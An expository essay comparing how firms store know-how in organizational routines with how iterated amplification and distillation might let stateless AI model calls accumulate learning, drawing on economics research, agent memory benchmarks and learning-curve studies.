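# Organizational routines and iterated distillation as stores of learned know-how

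## Workers who leave and model calls that remember nothing

Organizational routines and iterated distillation are two ways for a group to keep what it has learned when its workers do not stay. The idea of routines comes from economics, where a routine is a repeated, coordinated pattern of action by several members of an organization. Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter (1982) argued in *Skills* and the next chapter of *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* that a firm stores its working knowledge mainly in such patterns. Iterated distillation comes from AI research. It is the training step of iterated amplification, which Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* for tasks too large for one person to judge. Developers combine many short calls to an AI model to work through a task, then train the next model to give the combined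 answers directly.

In both settings the individual contributor is temporary. An employee stays for some years and then retires or takes another job. A model call may last a few seconds, and nothing from it carries over to the next call unless someone arranges for that.

### What a call keeps

A language model takes in text and produces text. Apart from some random variation, its output depends on its weights and its context. The weights are numbers inside the model that are set by training and stay the same while people use it. The context is the text the model receives for one call: the instructions, the question, any documents, and whatever the model has written so far. It is gone when the call ends. In a stateless call, the model has nothing from earlier uses except what is in its weights or what someone puts into its context.

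A model call retains nothing from earlier calls, though chat products hide this. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for programmers who build on the company's Claude models, describes the interface as stateless, which means the programmer sends the whole conversation again with every new message. The programmer can even write Claude's earlier replies, because the model has no separate record to compare them with. A newer feature, still in beta, stores the conversation on Anthropic's side, but a stored thread expires five minutes after its last request. Products that seem to remember a user for longer rely on external memory, meaning notes, files, tools or code kept outside the model's weights, which the software reads back into the context. Anthropic's *Memory tool*, for example, lets Claude write files in one session and open them in another.

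Suppose a bank uses an agent (a model that can operate software over many steps) to handle customers' requests. On Monday a customer wants a fee refunded. The agent searches several hundred policy documents, follows two wrong leads, finds the rule that applies, and makes the refund. On Tuesday another customer asks for the same thing. The weights are the same as on Monday and the context is new, so the agent starts the search again and may well follow the same wrong leads.

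Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, had an agent attempt 97 simulated banking tasks four times each. The agent could search about 700 policy documents but carried nothing from one attempt to the next. With the model Mistral Large, it solved about six tasks per pass and did no better on the fourth pass than on the first. It solved thirteen tasks at least once but only three every time. With Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger model, it solved about 24 per pass, also without improving, and failed roughly three in ten of the tasks it had solved on the previous pass. The researchers work for a company that sells memory systems for agents, so they have a reason to stress the problem, but the lack of improvement is hardly in dispute because nothing in the set-up could have made the agent improve.

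The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel complained in a 2025 essay that the fundamental problem with language models is that they "don't get better over time the way a human would" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*). A model may pick up a user's preferences during a session, but it loses them when the session ends.

### Splitting a task among many calls

Developers build large systems out of such calls partly because a context holds a limited amount of text, and a long project exceeds that limit. VentureBeat's *Anthropic says it solved the long-running AI agent problem* quotes a post in which Anthropic's engineers described long-running agents as working in separate sessions, each of which "begins with no memory of what came before."

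Iterated amplification uses short, separate calls for a different reason, which is to make the work easier to check. Training a model on a task requires someone who can tell good answers from bad ones. Christiano and colleagues pointed to tasks "beyond human scale", such as making economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network, where no single person can take in enough to judge the result. They proposed dividing such tasks until each piece is small enough for a person to do or judge.

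The result is a decomposition tree, in which a task is split into subtasks, and those into further subtasks, with a separate call for each. For example, the task might be to identify the largest risks in a hundred-page design document. The person or model at the top asks a subquestion, perhaps about one component, receives an answer, asks another, and then writes its own answer from the replies without reading all hundred pages. Whoever receives a subquestion can divide it again, until the questions at the bottom depend on isolated facts in the document.

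A thought experiment in *Factored Cognition*, a project of the research non-profit Ought, illustrates the scale. You have fifteen minutes to answer a question, and you can hand up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself, who also have fifteen minutes each but work so fast that their answers seem to arrive at once. Using all 100 copies adds 25 hours of work. If each copy can use 100 more, the next layer adds 10,000 contributions and 2,500 hours, which is more than a year of full-time work. In general, if every call can make *k* further calls, the layer *d* steps below the top holds *k*<sup>*d*</sup> calls, and each contributor sees only a small part of the whole.

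Christiano calls the ideal version HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH". In HCH, a person answers questions with the help of a machine that gives exactly the answers the same person would give if they also had the machine. The person therefore consults a copy of themselves, who consults another copy, without end. Nobody can build this, but iterated amplification approaches it in rounds. Each round starts with amplification, in which an overseer answers questions with the help of several calls to the current model. Developers then train a model to give those answers directly, a step called distillation, and the improved model serves as the helper in the next round.

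Keeping the calls short makes the work easy for a person to check and examples of it cheaper to collect from people. Keeping them separate limits what can influence an answer. Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, compared several ways of getting models to reason in writing. When the model answered each subquestion in a fresh context, it had less opportunity to draw on the original question without saying so, and its written reasoning matched the real basis of its answers more closely. A reviewer who reads one such call sees everything that went into it except the weights. If calls built up private experience, the reviewer would need to know that history too. The lack of memory is therefore partly deliberate, and removing it would make the work somewhat harder to check.

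It is uncertain how widely the approach applies. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that the subtasks still require judgement and that existing schemes cannot properly recombine answers that are uncertain and depend on one another. For instance, they count two subanswers that rest on the same doubtful source as independent pieces of evidence. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) adds that subtasks can be underspecified or lack necessary context, and leaves open which tasks can be usefully divided.

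Some tasks look hard to divide because people normally spend weeks learning how to do them. A problem halfway through a mathematics textbook is easy enough for a reader who has done the earlier exercises. Newcomers working on it in turn for fifteen minutes each would need someone to write down everything those exercises taught, and it is not obvious that anyone could.

### Why a firm is a useful comparison

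In *Long-running Agents*, Osmani quotes Anthropic's comparison of the difficulty to a software project whose engineers work in shifts, with each new engineer arriving knowing nothing of what happened on the previous shift. Osmani writes that without some way of handing over the work, every change of shift is a disaster for productivity.

Factories and hospitals keep running as shifts change, and over a few decades a firm may replace nearly all of its staff and still make the same product to the same standard. Organizational memory is whatever lets an organization keep doing what it has learned to do, wherever it is stored. The question is how a firm maintains this memory, and whether a system of stateless model calls has an equivalent.

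Employees seldom all leave together, so a newcomer usually joins people who already know the job. In a decomposition tree, however, each worker is a model call that ends after a single piece of work, so any lasting know-how must be stored either in the weights the calls share or in something the system writes down.

### Kinds of knowledge

Whether a store works well may depend on what is kept in it. A worker can learn a general procedure, such as how to reconcile two sets of accounts, or a fact about the world, such as the rate of a national sales tax. A worker can also learn facts about one workplace, such as that a particular manager must approve this branch's refunds over a certain sum, or that one supplier's invoices always arrive with the wrong date. A developer can gather training material on general procedures and facts about the world almost anywhere, because they hold in many places,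 but facts about one workplace may exist nowhere else. Tablan and colleagues designed their experiment around this difference, reasoning that most organizations have internal knowledge that no model was trained on.

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a test of whether agents improve with experience in office work, divides reusable knowledge more finely, into five forms. Two of them, "tools and skills" and "strategy", are mostly general procedure. Domain knowledge covers professional rules and conventions, which count here as facts about the world. User context (what a particular client or manager prefers) and data dependency (what earlier files and results contain) belong to one workplace. These matches are approximate, since a strategy that works in one office may fail in another.

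Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person or machine can use but cannot fully put into words. The term comes from the scientist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who summed up the idea as "We know more than we can tell." Polanyi's example, which Nelson and Winter repeat, is a swimmer. Swimmers stay afloat largely by keeping some air in their lungs when they breathe out and taking in more than usual when they breathe in. Most swimmers do not know that they do this. A swimming teacher may not know it either, and then teaches mainly by noticing and rewarding improvements that the pupil makes by chance.

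Knowledge can be more or less tacit. Nelson and Winter judged that words convey elementary algebra better than carpentry, and carpentry better than gymnastics. They cite a written description of how to land an airplane, which a student could memorize in minutes and still be unable to land one. But they note that people on the ground have talked untrained passengers through a landing by radio, so people can put a good deal of tacit knowledge into words when the incentive is strong enough. Speed also limits what instructions can convey, since nobody can follow detailed ones in the middle of a tennis serve.

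They allowed in a footnote that a complex machine may embody something like tacit knowledge, because it works although nobody can explain how. The weights of a trained model fit this description well. The context does not fit as well, because calls in a decomposition tree pass everything to one another as text. Text can convey more than its writer could explain, since a worked example can convey more than a stated rule. Still, a call can use a skill that is hard to write down only if the skill is already in the weights.

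The banking test hints at how much a written rule leaves out. According to Tablan and colleagues, the best published models solve about 25% of its tasks when they must search for the relevant policies, and only about 40% when the designers place the decisive documents in the context. Having the right documents was clearly not enough, though some of the remaining failures are probably slips in a long conversation that have nothing to do with tacit knowledge.

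### What counts as learning on the job

On-the-job learning is improvement from the results of one's own work in a particular place, usable on the next task there. Four tests make the definition easier to apply:

1. It draws on the results of the worker's own actions. A bank clerk who reads the manual has learned something, but a clerk who sees a payment bounce and finds out why has learned it on the job.
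2. It covers facts peculiar to the place, and not only skills that the worker could have acquired anywhere.
3. It is usable on the next task. A lesson that reaches the clerk in next year's training course comes too late for tomorrow's customer.
4. It accumulates. The lessons of the second month add to those of the first and do not push them out.

Neural networks can have trouble accumulating what they learn. According to *Continual Learning Exam*, researchers found in 1989 that training a network on one thing after another could overwrite what it had learned before, because the new training changes the same weights.

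A stateless call can pass two of the tests while it runs. The bank's agent sees that a search has failed, tries another, and finds a rule that only this bank has. It has then drawn on its own results and picked up a local fact. It fails the other two tests because none of this carries over to the next customer's request.

*Continual Learning Exam* offers a compact way to say what would have to change. Let θ stand for the weights, *s* for whatever the system retains outside them, and *e* for the experience available at step *n*. Learning is then an update *U*:

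(θ<sub>*n*+1</sub>, *s*<sub>*n*+1</sub>) = *U*<sub>*n*</sub>(θ<sub>*n*</sub>, *s*<sub>*n*</sub>, *e*<sub>*n*</sub>)

A bare stateless call changes neither θ nor *s*, while external memory changes *s* and distillation changes θ. The formula covers more than on-the-job learning, because *e* may include material that someone else supplied, and a change in θ or *s* could meet only some of the four tests.

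The benchmark results suggest that changing *s* alone does not yet get agents very far. The benchmark has 120 tasks of five levels each, with later assignments building on earlier ones. The agents keep notes and skills while their weights stay fixed. The best system, Claude Code running the model Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the levels and finished all five in 23.3% of the tasks. These scores reflect ability as well as learning, because an agent that fails a level never reaches the later ones, and a low score could just mean that the assignments are hard.

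Iterated amplification instead changes the model's weights, by training on answers produced by a tree of memoryless model calls. This training may give the system what a human worker gains by learning on the job, or part of the know-how may still have to be kept elsewhere, as it is in a firm.

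## How routines store what a firm knows

Textbook economics gave Nelson and Winter little help in explaining where a firm keeps its know-how. It treated the firm as a single rational actor that picks the most profitable option, and it summed up the firm's technical knowledge in a production function, a formula that gives the output for each combination of inputs. Winter (2016), in *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research*, recalls that both had serious reservations about that formula as a picture of productive knowledge. The formula gives what a firm can make but does not explain how a large group of people manages to make it when none of them understands the whole process. Nelson and Winter's own account begins with the skills of one person.

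### From skills to routines

*Skills* defines a skill as the ability to carry out a smooth, coordinated sequence of actions that usually achieves its purpose in its normal setting. Each step sets off the next, and the performer selects most of the details without noticing. A touch-typist can type "through" without thinking but has to slow down for the same letters in reverse, because the order of the strokes is part of the skill. An experienced driver stays on the road without the conscious decisions a learner has to make.

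Automatic selection makes skilled people fast but also causes mistakes. A driver who sets out for the hardware store on a Saturday may take the ramp that leads to work. An American driving for the first time in London still has the skill, but the usual responses no longer fit what the driver sees. Every skill depends on familiar conditions, many of which the performer has never noticed and so could not list for a successor.

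Nelson and Winter apply these points to organizations in two ways. First, members use their skills at work, so the organization cannot put into words what its members cannot. Second, they draw an analogy: "Routines are the skills of an organization." A firm carries out a routine without the attention of its top managers, much as a typist types without watching each finger.

They had in mind large organizations that keep supplying visibly the same thing, such as hand tools or second-grade lessons. Research laboratories and consulting firms, whose main business is bringing about change, fit less well. In a footnote they suggest that a company with many separate sites may keep its memory mainly at those sites. They ask, but do not answer, how much changes when one corporation hands a working plant over to another.

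### Knowing one's job

In a firm whose operation is fully routine, this month's situations repeat last month's, and people handle them in the same way. Each member has a repertoire, the set of skills and routines they could perform in suitable conditions. A lathe operator's repertoire may include driving a truck, cooking bacon and eggs, and machining parts for a product the firm dropped three years ago. The firm needs the operator to keep up only the few skills the present job uses, and nobody else at the plant needs to know about the others.

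A member also has to know which routine to perform and when. Members learn this from messages, a term Nelson and Winter use broadly to include a supervisor's orders, remarks about what somebody needs, hand signals, gauge readings, the clock at the start of the day, and an invoice in the mail. Many messages are by-products of other work. When a worker on an assembly line finishes a task and the half-built car reaches the next station, its arrival makes the next operation possible and also signals that the operation is due.

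A newcomer who can tell the time still does not know what to do at about ten o'clock on the last working day of the month. Newcomers also have to learn the language of the workplace. According to Nelson and Winter, people in an organization speak a dialect full of local names for parts, customers and places, in which words such as "promptly" and "too hot" have local meanings. Even a clear instruction often omits where to find the things it mentions, because people who have been there for a while already know.

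These elements work together as a circuit. A customer's order arrives, a clerk interprets it as a call to do something, and what the clerk does becomes a message to somebody else, whose response is another message. A firm could hire people with all the right skills, buy the right equipment, and obtain a full technical description of the process, and still be unable to produce anything because its members couldn't interpret one another's messages correctly.

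In such a system, nobody needs to know anyone else's job or be able to describe the whole procedure. The system may store far more than one person could remember or any chief engineer could direct. Members can even preserve a step whose purpose they have forgotten. In *The Concept of a Routine*, Hodgson (2004) retells an anecdote from Elting Morison about an expert who studied film of motorized artillery crews in the Second World War. The expert could not explain why the crews paused for three seconds before firing. An old soldier who was watching realized that the pause dated from the time when horses pulled the guns and somebody had to hold and calm them just before the shot.

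### Remembering by doing

The theory's central claim is that organizations "remember by doing". Each time members perform a routine, they refresh their skills and the associations between a message and the right response. A firm that makes the same product every day therefore maintains its memory at almost no extra cost, because the same work earns revenue.

Nelson and Winter argue that written records matter to firms but could never be enough, and that people often do not write down even what they could. Language is part of the problem, because a text presents one thing after another, and a writer who includes every detail tends to lose sight of how the details fit together. This is worse for an organization than for one person, since many people can divide up the details but not the work of seeing the whole. The other obstacle is cost. In practice, whether anyone thinks a procedure is worth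 describing matters more than whether somebody could describe it in principle. Members may consult the written description of a routine only when it breaks down, to find out what has gone wrong.

Routines are a limited store of know-how because they cover only what the firm actually does. A person who uses a skill briefly every year or two cannot perform it as smoothly or reliably as someone who uses it five days a week. When one member makes a mistake, colleagues also face an unfamiliar situation, for which they may have no routine.

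A large firm can run an extremely complicated process if the process stays the same, because each member practices one small part of it every day. Keeping many responses ready for different occasions is much harder, because members would have to remember each response, and the signal for it, across long gaps. A firm can hold drills or keep a standby unit that only practices, but these are expensive and produce nothing else. Drills are also poorer practice because they never quite match the real event. Nelson and Winter conclude that organizations are bad at improvising. Without the right routine, an organization may not manage even the awkward response of a person who lacks the right skill.

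Their support for all this comes mainly from everyday examples and from reasoning about costs. Field and laboratory measurements came later.

### Members' heads and what surrounds them

According to Nelson and Winter, a firm's knowledge is stored primarily in the memories of its individual members. These memories hold the members' skills, their command of the local dialect and, above all, the links between messages and performances. Nelson and Winter accept that there is "substantial truth" in the view that an organization's knowledge reduces to what its members know.

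They add that this knowledge works only in a context. The context includes the files, manuals, message boards and computer storage that the organization routinely maintains, as well as its equipment and the layout of the workplace. A fire destroys information as well as property, because the survivors lose the surroundings that gave their knowledge its meaning. The most important part of the context is what all the other members know. For example, a worker on the ground may see that a crane's hook should come down slightly and give the hand signal for "down a little more", but this doesn't help if the crane operator cannot read the signal.

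Knowledge of a signal seems to be located in individual heads, with one member remembering the gesture and another its meaning. But the crew can use the signal only because these memories fit together, and they fit because the members have worked together. If the firm replaces the operator with an equally good one from a site that uses different signals, the crew's members are individually as skilled as before, but for a while the crew cannot do the job. An inventory of individual skills would miss this loss unless it also recorded whose signals each member could read.

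### Routine as truce

Routines also depend on members being willing to do what they know how to do, even though their interests diverge. Nelson and Winter argue that routine operation therefore involves a truce. Members are content to work to their usual standard, with the usual amount of complaint, and managers do not press for more.

The usual standard may be well below the official one. In a nine-to-five workplace, very little may get done before 9:30 or after 4:45. Staff miss deadlines by a familiar margin, and may judge how urgent a request is by how panicked or angry the sender sounds. Their colleagues expect this and allow for it, so a few people could disrupt the work by suddenly following the rules.

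Supervision is part of the arrangement. Some shop clerks would ignore customers if the manager never checked, so the manager checks now and then, which limits the problem. But supervisors cannot watch most skilled work closely enough to control it, so within the limits they enforce, the firm has to rely on incentives such as pay for measured output, the appeal of the work itself, and the hope of later reward.

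Most terms of the truce are unwritten. They emerge from how the parties dealt with earlier incidents, which makes any new proposal risky. A sensible suggestion can look like an attack on someone's position, and members may rebuff even a harmless one to show that they are on their guard. As a result, the firm may never make an improvement that looks easy to an outsider. The truce helps preserve what the firm knows how to do, but it can also stop the firm from using something better that some of its members already know.

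### When a key person leaves

A firm has to impose its routines on a changing set of people and machines. It selects newcomers who seem to suit the routine, teaches them the local system and dialect, and monitors the results. If these steps fail, it may adapt the routine to the people and machines it can get. Much of this work is itself routine. Many departures do little harm, because the market may supply another person who can run the machine, or the supervisor may already know everything the departing employee knew.

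A firm is vulnerable when only one person holds important knowledge that is specific to the firm. This knowledge may be tacit, such as a feel for which of several competing demands should come first, or easy to state but unwritten. Nelson and Winter mention the first names and favorite pastimes of a region's important customers, and what to do when a particular machine begins to vibrate too much.

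If that person leaves without warning, the successor has to work out much of the job from whatever clues remain and the advice of people in neighboring jobs. That advice is not fully trustworthy, because those people may see a chance to redefine the vacant job in their own favor. The successor also has different habits. The successor is therefore unlikely to copy the old performance closely, and the routine "will mutate", a term the theory borrows from biology.

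Mutations in a routine can be improvements, but Nelson and Winter expect most of them to do harm. The parts of a complex organization depend closely on one another, so a change that looks like an obvious gain to one employee can cause trouble elsewhere. Nobody understands the whole organization well enough to foresee this reliably, least of all a new employee. Firms that survive tend to resist such changes. They look for adaptable replacements, and established staff discourage newcomers' ideas, partly to protect a truce that suits them.

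With enough notice, the incumbent can train a successor. How well this works depends on how much of the knowledge is tacit, whether the rarer parts of the job come up during training, and whether the incumbent wants the successor to do well.

The theory therefore implies that a firm can absorb many scattered departures and still suffer badly from a single one. It also allows for losses too gradual for anyone to trace to their cause. For example, the quality of the staff may slowly decline if pay falls a little behind what other employers offer.

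### Copying a plant

Polanyi saw a Hungarian factory import a machine for blowing light bulbs that failed for a whole year to produce a single flawless bulb, although an identical machine was working well in Germany. Nelson and Winter use this case to challenge standard production theory's assumption that a firm can double its output by building an identical plant with an identical workforce.

A firm that already runs a successful plant has an advantage in building a second, because the first can serve as a template. Nobody needs to write a complete account of how it works. For each role that requires important local knowledge, the firm can send the future holder to watch or train with the present one, or it can transfer the present holder to the new plant and leave a trained successor in the old one. The new roles should fit together because the old ones did, if the firm copies each of them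 accurately enough. If something goes wrong, people can look at the original plant.

Moving a few experienced workers from an old plant to a new one can save a workforce of beginners a great deal of learning. This need not disrupt the old plant much, since nearly everyone there is experienced and isolated absences are routine.

Some parts of a plant's routines are hard to copy even at great expense. An employee may have taken years to acquire a skill, or may do a job well but teach it badly. Some employees will not want to reveal how easy their work is or which shortcuts they take. The firm is also unlikely to hire people whose relationships will support the same truce. Some mutation is therefore likely here too, though this matters little to the firm if the new plant works about as well. Nelson and Winter assume perfect copying to simplify the formal models later in the book, but they regard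 even close copying as doubtful.

A competitor who wants to imitate the plant cannot consult it as a template. If the product combines standard components in a new way, taking the product apart may be enough. Otherwise the competitor can try to hire the employees whom the owner would have sent to a second plant, and must work out the rest alone.

### The behavior or the capacity behind it

Nelson and Winter use the word "routine" loosely. It can mean a repeated pattern of activity, an individual's skill, or a firm's habitual way of approaching new problems. Hodgson objects that one term cannot usefully cover both a capacity and the behavior that results from it. If a routine were the behavior itself, the routines of a firm that works from nine to five would vanish every evening and reappear the next morning. Hodgson therefore defines a routine as a stored capacity that the right cue triggers,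 as long as the same people are able and disposed to work together again in the same context. In this sense, a routine is like a computer program rather than the program's output.

This correction seems right about storage. An action ends once people have performed it, so overnight a firm can keep only its capacity to repeat the pattern. Hodgson reports that Nelson and Winter later leaned toward this view, and in 2002 they described the routine as the organizational counterpart of an individual skill.

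The comparison with a program can mislead, however, because Nelson and Winter hold that a capacity decays if nobody exercises it, whereas an unused program stays the same. A firm keeps its routines when it closes for the night, but it would probably lose many of them if it closed for five years, even if it could rehire everyone. Behavior comes from the firm's stored know-how and also maintains it, which may be why the 1982 text moves so easily from one to the other.

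### The idea of a routine and its performance

Researchers who watched people at work found that routines vary more than the word "routine" suggests. *Organizational Routines as a Source of Continuous Change* (Feldman, 2000) described routines that changed as participants responded to the results of earlier rounds. When a performance goes wrong, participants may repair the routine so that it gives the intended result. When a success opens up new possibilities, they may expand the routine to use them. When the result is acceptable but falls short of an ideal, they may strive to do better next time.

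Feldman and Pentland (2003), in *Reconceptualizing organizational routines as a source of flexibility and change*, built a theory on such findings. They distinguished two aspects of every routine. The ostensive aspect is the general idea, such as "how we hire people", and the performative aspect is what particular people do at particular times and places. Participants need the idea to recognize and repeat the pattern, but the idea comes only from the performances. Each performance can therefore confirm the idea or change it a little, so a routine can produce change as well as stability.

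*What Is Routine Dynamics?* (Feldman, Pentland and colleagues) describes a Danish research laboratory whose directors worked around their university's hiring rules to get the kind of people they needed. Trying to satisfy both the university and the laboratory eventually changed how the directors saw the laboratory's work. Variation in a routine can also carry information. *Beyond Routines as Things* (Feldman, Pentland and colleagues, 2016) cites a study of patient handovers between intensive-care doctors, in which a doctor who gives the information out of order may be signaling that the case needs a longer conversation.

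This research conflicts with the 1982 account mainly over how much effort routines take. Nelson and Winter stress how automatic a routine becomes, whereas Feldman and colleagues hold that people have to work to produce the "same" pattern each time, and that the pattern is at most "stable for now". Feldman and colleagues also hold that when a firm moves a routine to another site, the people there have to work to recreate it.

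The difference is smaller than it first appears. Nelson and Winter already doubted that copies would be exact, and they describe how following a routine can lead to its revision. In one of their examples, a foreman follows the routine and calls in a repairman to fix a machine. The repairman fixes it and adds that the fault has become common since the supplier began making one part out of aluminum, so perhaps the operators should run the machine differently.

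Hodgson (2023) offers a different reply in *How stable routines can empower varied behaviors*. If a routine is a conditional disposition, a fixed routine can produce varied behavior because it responds differently to different cues. Hodgson's earlier paper gives the example of a firm that always sets its price at cost plus 20 percent, so the price changes whenever costs do.

This reply works well for the doctors, who may be following one stable rule about when to depart from the usual order. It works less well when participants repair, expand or strive, because the result of one performance then changes how they are disposed to act in the next. Hodgson's definition allows capacities to develop, but a conditional rule does not explain how they do so. Repairing, expanding and striving are also close to on-the-job learning.

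### Whether routines need a foundation in individuals

In *Organizational Routines*, Felin and Foss (2004) doubt the whole approach. They hold that social science should explain what groups do through the actions of individuals, a position called methodological individualism. They allow that routines may exist, but object that Nelson and Winter get from individual skill to organizational routine by metaphor, without a theory of how one gives rise to the other. As a result, they argue, "routine" becomes a catch-all for memory, strategy, incentives and anything else that makes a firm's behavior rigid. They also object that nobody has explained where routines come from, and quote Winter's admission that this question "deserves vastly more attention".

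Felin and Foss go too far in treating Nelson and Winter's account of routines as mere metaphor. Nelson and Winter do call individual behavior a metaphor for organizational behavior in one passage, but their account of repertoires, messages and interpretations is about what individual members know and do, and their discussion of the truce is about what those members want. The account is informal and describes a routine that is already running, so the complaint that it doesn't explain where routines come from is valid. The complaint that "routine" is a catch-all term also has some merit, because the 1982 text uses the word for so many things.

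Winter later argued in *Habit, Deliberation and Action* that some of the criticisms rest on questionable philosophical premises and tend to ignore the empirical research. But Winter accepts the core concern about the theory's picture of human nature and about how individuals relate to the organization. Winter proposes habit as the foundation, separating it clearly from deliberate decision and drawing on the philosopher John Dewey and recent psychology. Habit fits the theory better than rational choice would, since members who deliberated over every message could not keep a routine running smoothly.

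The two sides have since debated the matter in a single paper, *A Hegelian Dialogue on the Micro-Foundations of Organizational Routines and Capabilities*, in which Winter, Foss and colleagues present a thesis, an antithesis and an attempted synthesis, written by different scholars. The paper did not end the dispute, and in 2016 Winter still described the interaction of individuals, firms and markets as a challenging research agenda.

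Felin and Foss object, among other things, that able people have good reason to join good organizations, so an observer could mistake their talent for the quality of the organization's routines. A research group, for example, may do well because promising scientists chose to work there. Pointing to habits does not settle the question, because a successful firm might simply employ people with better habits. The objection is hard to answer by argument alone, since separating the two explanations would require seeing how a firm performs when its people change but its routines stay the same.

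## Evidence that know-how outlives the workers

A factory that adds a second shift comes close to a test of whether know-how outlives the workers, because new people start making the same product with the same equipment and procedures. Economists have studied plants that did this. They have also measured how fast firms lose what they learned in production, and those results offer less support for the idea that know-how lasts.

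### A second shift at a car plant

Levitt, List and Syverson (2013), in *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing*, analyzed a production year at a major carmaker's assembly plant. Learning by doing means getting better at making something by making it. The plant built close to 200,000 cars that year and recorded defects at hundreds of processes along the line. Defects per car fell from about 75 to about 25 in the first eight weeks, and more slowly after that.

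The second shift started after the first had made much of this progress, and its defect rate was close to the first shift's from the start. If the know-how had been mainly in the first shift's heads, the newcomers should have started with the high defect rate of the opening weeks. Talent is an unlikely explanation, because Syverson says in *Capitalisn't*, an article from his business school, Chicago Booth, that the second-shift workers were probably less experienced.

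The absence data support the same conclusion, since defects rose only modestly when more of the regular workers were away. Processes that caused many defects on one shift also tended to cause many on the other, although different people did the work. This suggests that much of the problem came from the equipment, the parts or the design of the task.

Levitt and colleagues concluded that the plant's workers were an important means of acquiring know-how but did not themselves hold most of it. For example, a worker may notice that a part keeps going in crooked. Once an engineer changes the tool that holds the part, everyone who does the job later benefits, including people who never heard of the problem. The plant had systems for this, including whiteboards for tracking problems.

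These findings fit poorly with Nelson and Winter's view that a firm's knowledge is primarily in its members' memories, because most of the new knowledge at this plant seems to have been held elsewhere. But the plant kept its first shift throughout, and supervisors, engineers and experienced workers were still there to help the newcomers. A stand-in for an absent worker worked between skilled colleagues. The study therefore shows that a firm can quickly pass on know-how to people who did not develop it, but not that the plant could have replaced everyone at once.

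*An empirical investigation of the microstructure of knowledge acquisition and transfer* (Epple, Argote and Murphy, 1996) had earlier examined the same question at another manufacturing plant and also found that much of the first shift's know-how carried over to the second.

Simon (1989), in *Bounded Rationality and Organizational Learning*, described a cleaner test. One group of five people learns to share information through a leader, and another group of five learns to pass it around a circle. The experimenter then lets members talk to anyone in their own group, and swaps people between the groups one at a time until the groups have exchanged all their original members. Simon predicted that each group would keep its original pattern, since every newcomer joins four people who already follow it. He believed that somebody had run this experiment but could not find the reference.

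Jacobs and Campbell had run a similar experiment in 1961, using a judgment instead of a task. A fixed point of light in a dark room seems to move, and people are unsure how far. The experimenters planted actors who gave greatly inflated estimates, then replaced the members of each group one by one. After the last actor left, the estimates stayed inflated for another four or five replacements before newcomers drifted back to what they would have said alone. A pattern can survive for a while after the people who started it have left, even when it is wrong and nobody gains by keeping it.

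### A routine that two people develop

Cohen and Bacdayan (1994), in *Organizational Routines Are Stored as Procedural Memory*, used a card game to study how individuals remember their parts of a shared routine. Procedural memory is memory for how to do things, such as riding a bicycle, and much of it is tacit. Declarative memory is memory for facts and events.

The game uses six cards: the two, three and four of a red suit and of a black suit. Two players hold one card each. Another card lies on a space called the target, one lies face up beside it, and two lie face down. Each player sees only their own card, the target card and the face-up card. They take turns swapping their card for one on the board or passing, and they win by getting the red two onto the target. One player, Colorkeeper, may swap with the target only if the color of the card there stays the same, and the other, Numberkeeper,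 only if the number does, so they usually need each other's help to win.

Egidi (1995), in *Routines, Hierarchies of Problems, Procedural Behaviour*, repeated the experiment with 32 pairs, who all played the same 40 deals, and printed the moves that each pair made on one of them. In that deal Colorkeeper holds the red two, the target is the black three, and the face-up card is the black two. Colorkeeper cannot put a red card on a black one. The quickest pairs solved the problem in four moves:

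1. Colorkeeper swaps the red two for the face-up black two.
2. Numberkeeper picks up the red two, leaving another card in its place.
3. Colorkeeper swaps the black two for the black three on the target, which keeps the color.
4. Numberkeeper swaps the red two for the black two, which keeps the number.

Five pairs played it this way. Six other pairs used a five-move solution in which Colorkeeper keeps the red two and waits for Numberkeeper to turn the target red. One pair made twenty moves.

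Cohen and Bacdayan reported that their pairs developed interlocking patterns with the main features of organizational routines. They also reported that the players' behavior supported the idea that each person stored their own part as procedural memory. Cohen (2012), in *Perceiving and Remembering Routine Action*, later summarized this and similar experiments, in which players came to act fast and forgot slowly but sometimes used a familiar sequence where it did not fit. Experienced players got their next card ready while waiting for the move they knew their partner was about to make.

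Cohen also retells a story from the Cuban missile crisis that shows how such memory can misfire. Soviet soldiers landing at Havana had orders to wear civilian clothes to avoid notice. They wore them, but then formed ranks on the dock and marched away.

Egidi doubts that players memorize whole routines. Three cards are hidden from each player at the start, and they can lie in six arrangements, so planning for all of them would take more memory and calculation than most people have. Players seem to learn a few personal if-then rules, some about the cards and some about the partner's last move. The pair's routine, as an observer would see it, comes from both players' rules, and neither player needs to know the other's. This fits Hodgson's view that a routine is a stored capacity, but it also means that the whole sequence may not be in anyone's memory.

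The experiment provides less evidence about turnover than its title might suggest. A player who remembers a skill for weeks cannot help a partner after leaving the game. The players had to keep everything they learned in their heads, because the cards and rules stored none of it. At the car plant, people could change the tools, so some of what they learned could be stored outside their heads.

### Learning curves and the rate of forgetting

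A learning curve shows how the cost of making something falls as the maker gains experience. A common form is

*C* = *aK*<sup>−*b*</sup>

where *C* is the cost of the next unit, *K* is the maker's experience, *a* is the cost when *K* is one, and *b* gives the speed of learning. If *b* is about 0.32, each doubling of experience cuts the cost by 20 percent.

The simplest version measures experience by everything the firm has ever made, so experience can never fall. Researchers who suspect that firms forget let it shrink:

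*K*<sub>*t*</sub> = λ*K*<sub>*t*−1</sub> + *q*<sub>*t*</sub>

Here *q*<sub>*t*</sub> is output in month *t*, and λ is the share of last month's experience that still counts. The depreciation rate is 1 − λ.

Suppose a plant makes 100 units a month for a year and then closes for a year. If it forgets nothing, it reopens with 1,200 units of experience and its costs are unchanged. If it retains 75 percent of its experience each month (λ = 0.75), it has about 387 units of experience when it closes and about 12 when it reopens, and the next unit costs three times as much as before the closure. If λ is 0.95, experience falls from about 919 units to 497, and the cost rises by only 22 percent.

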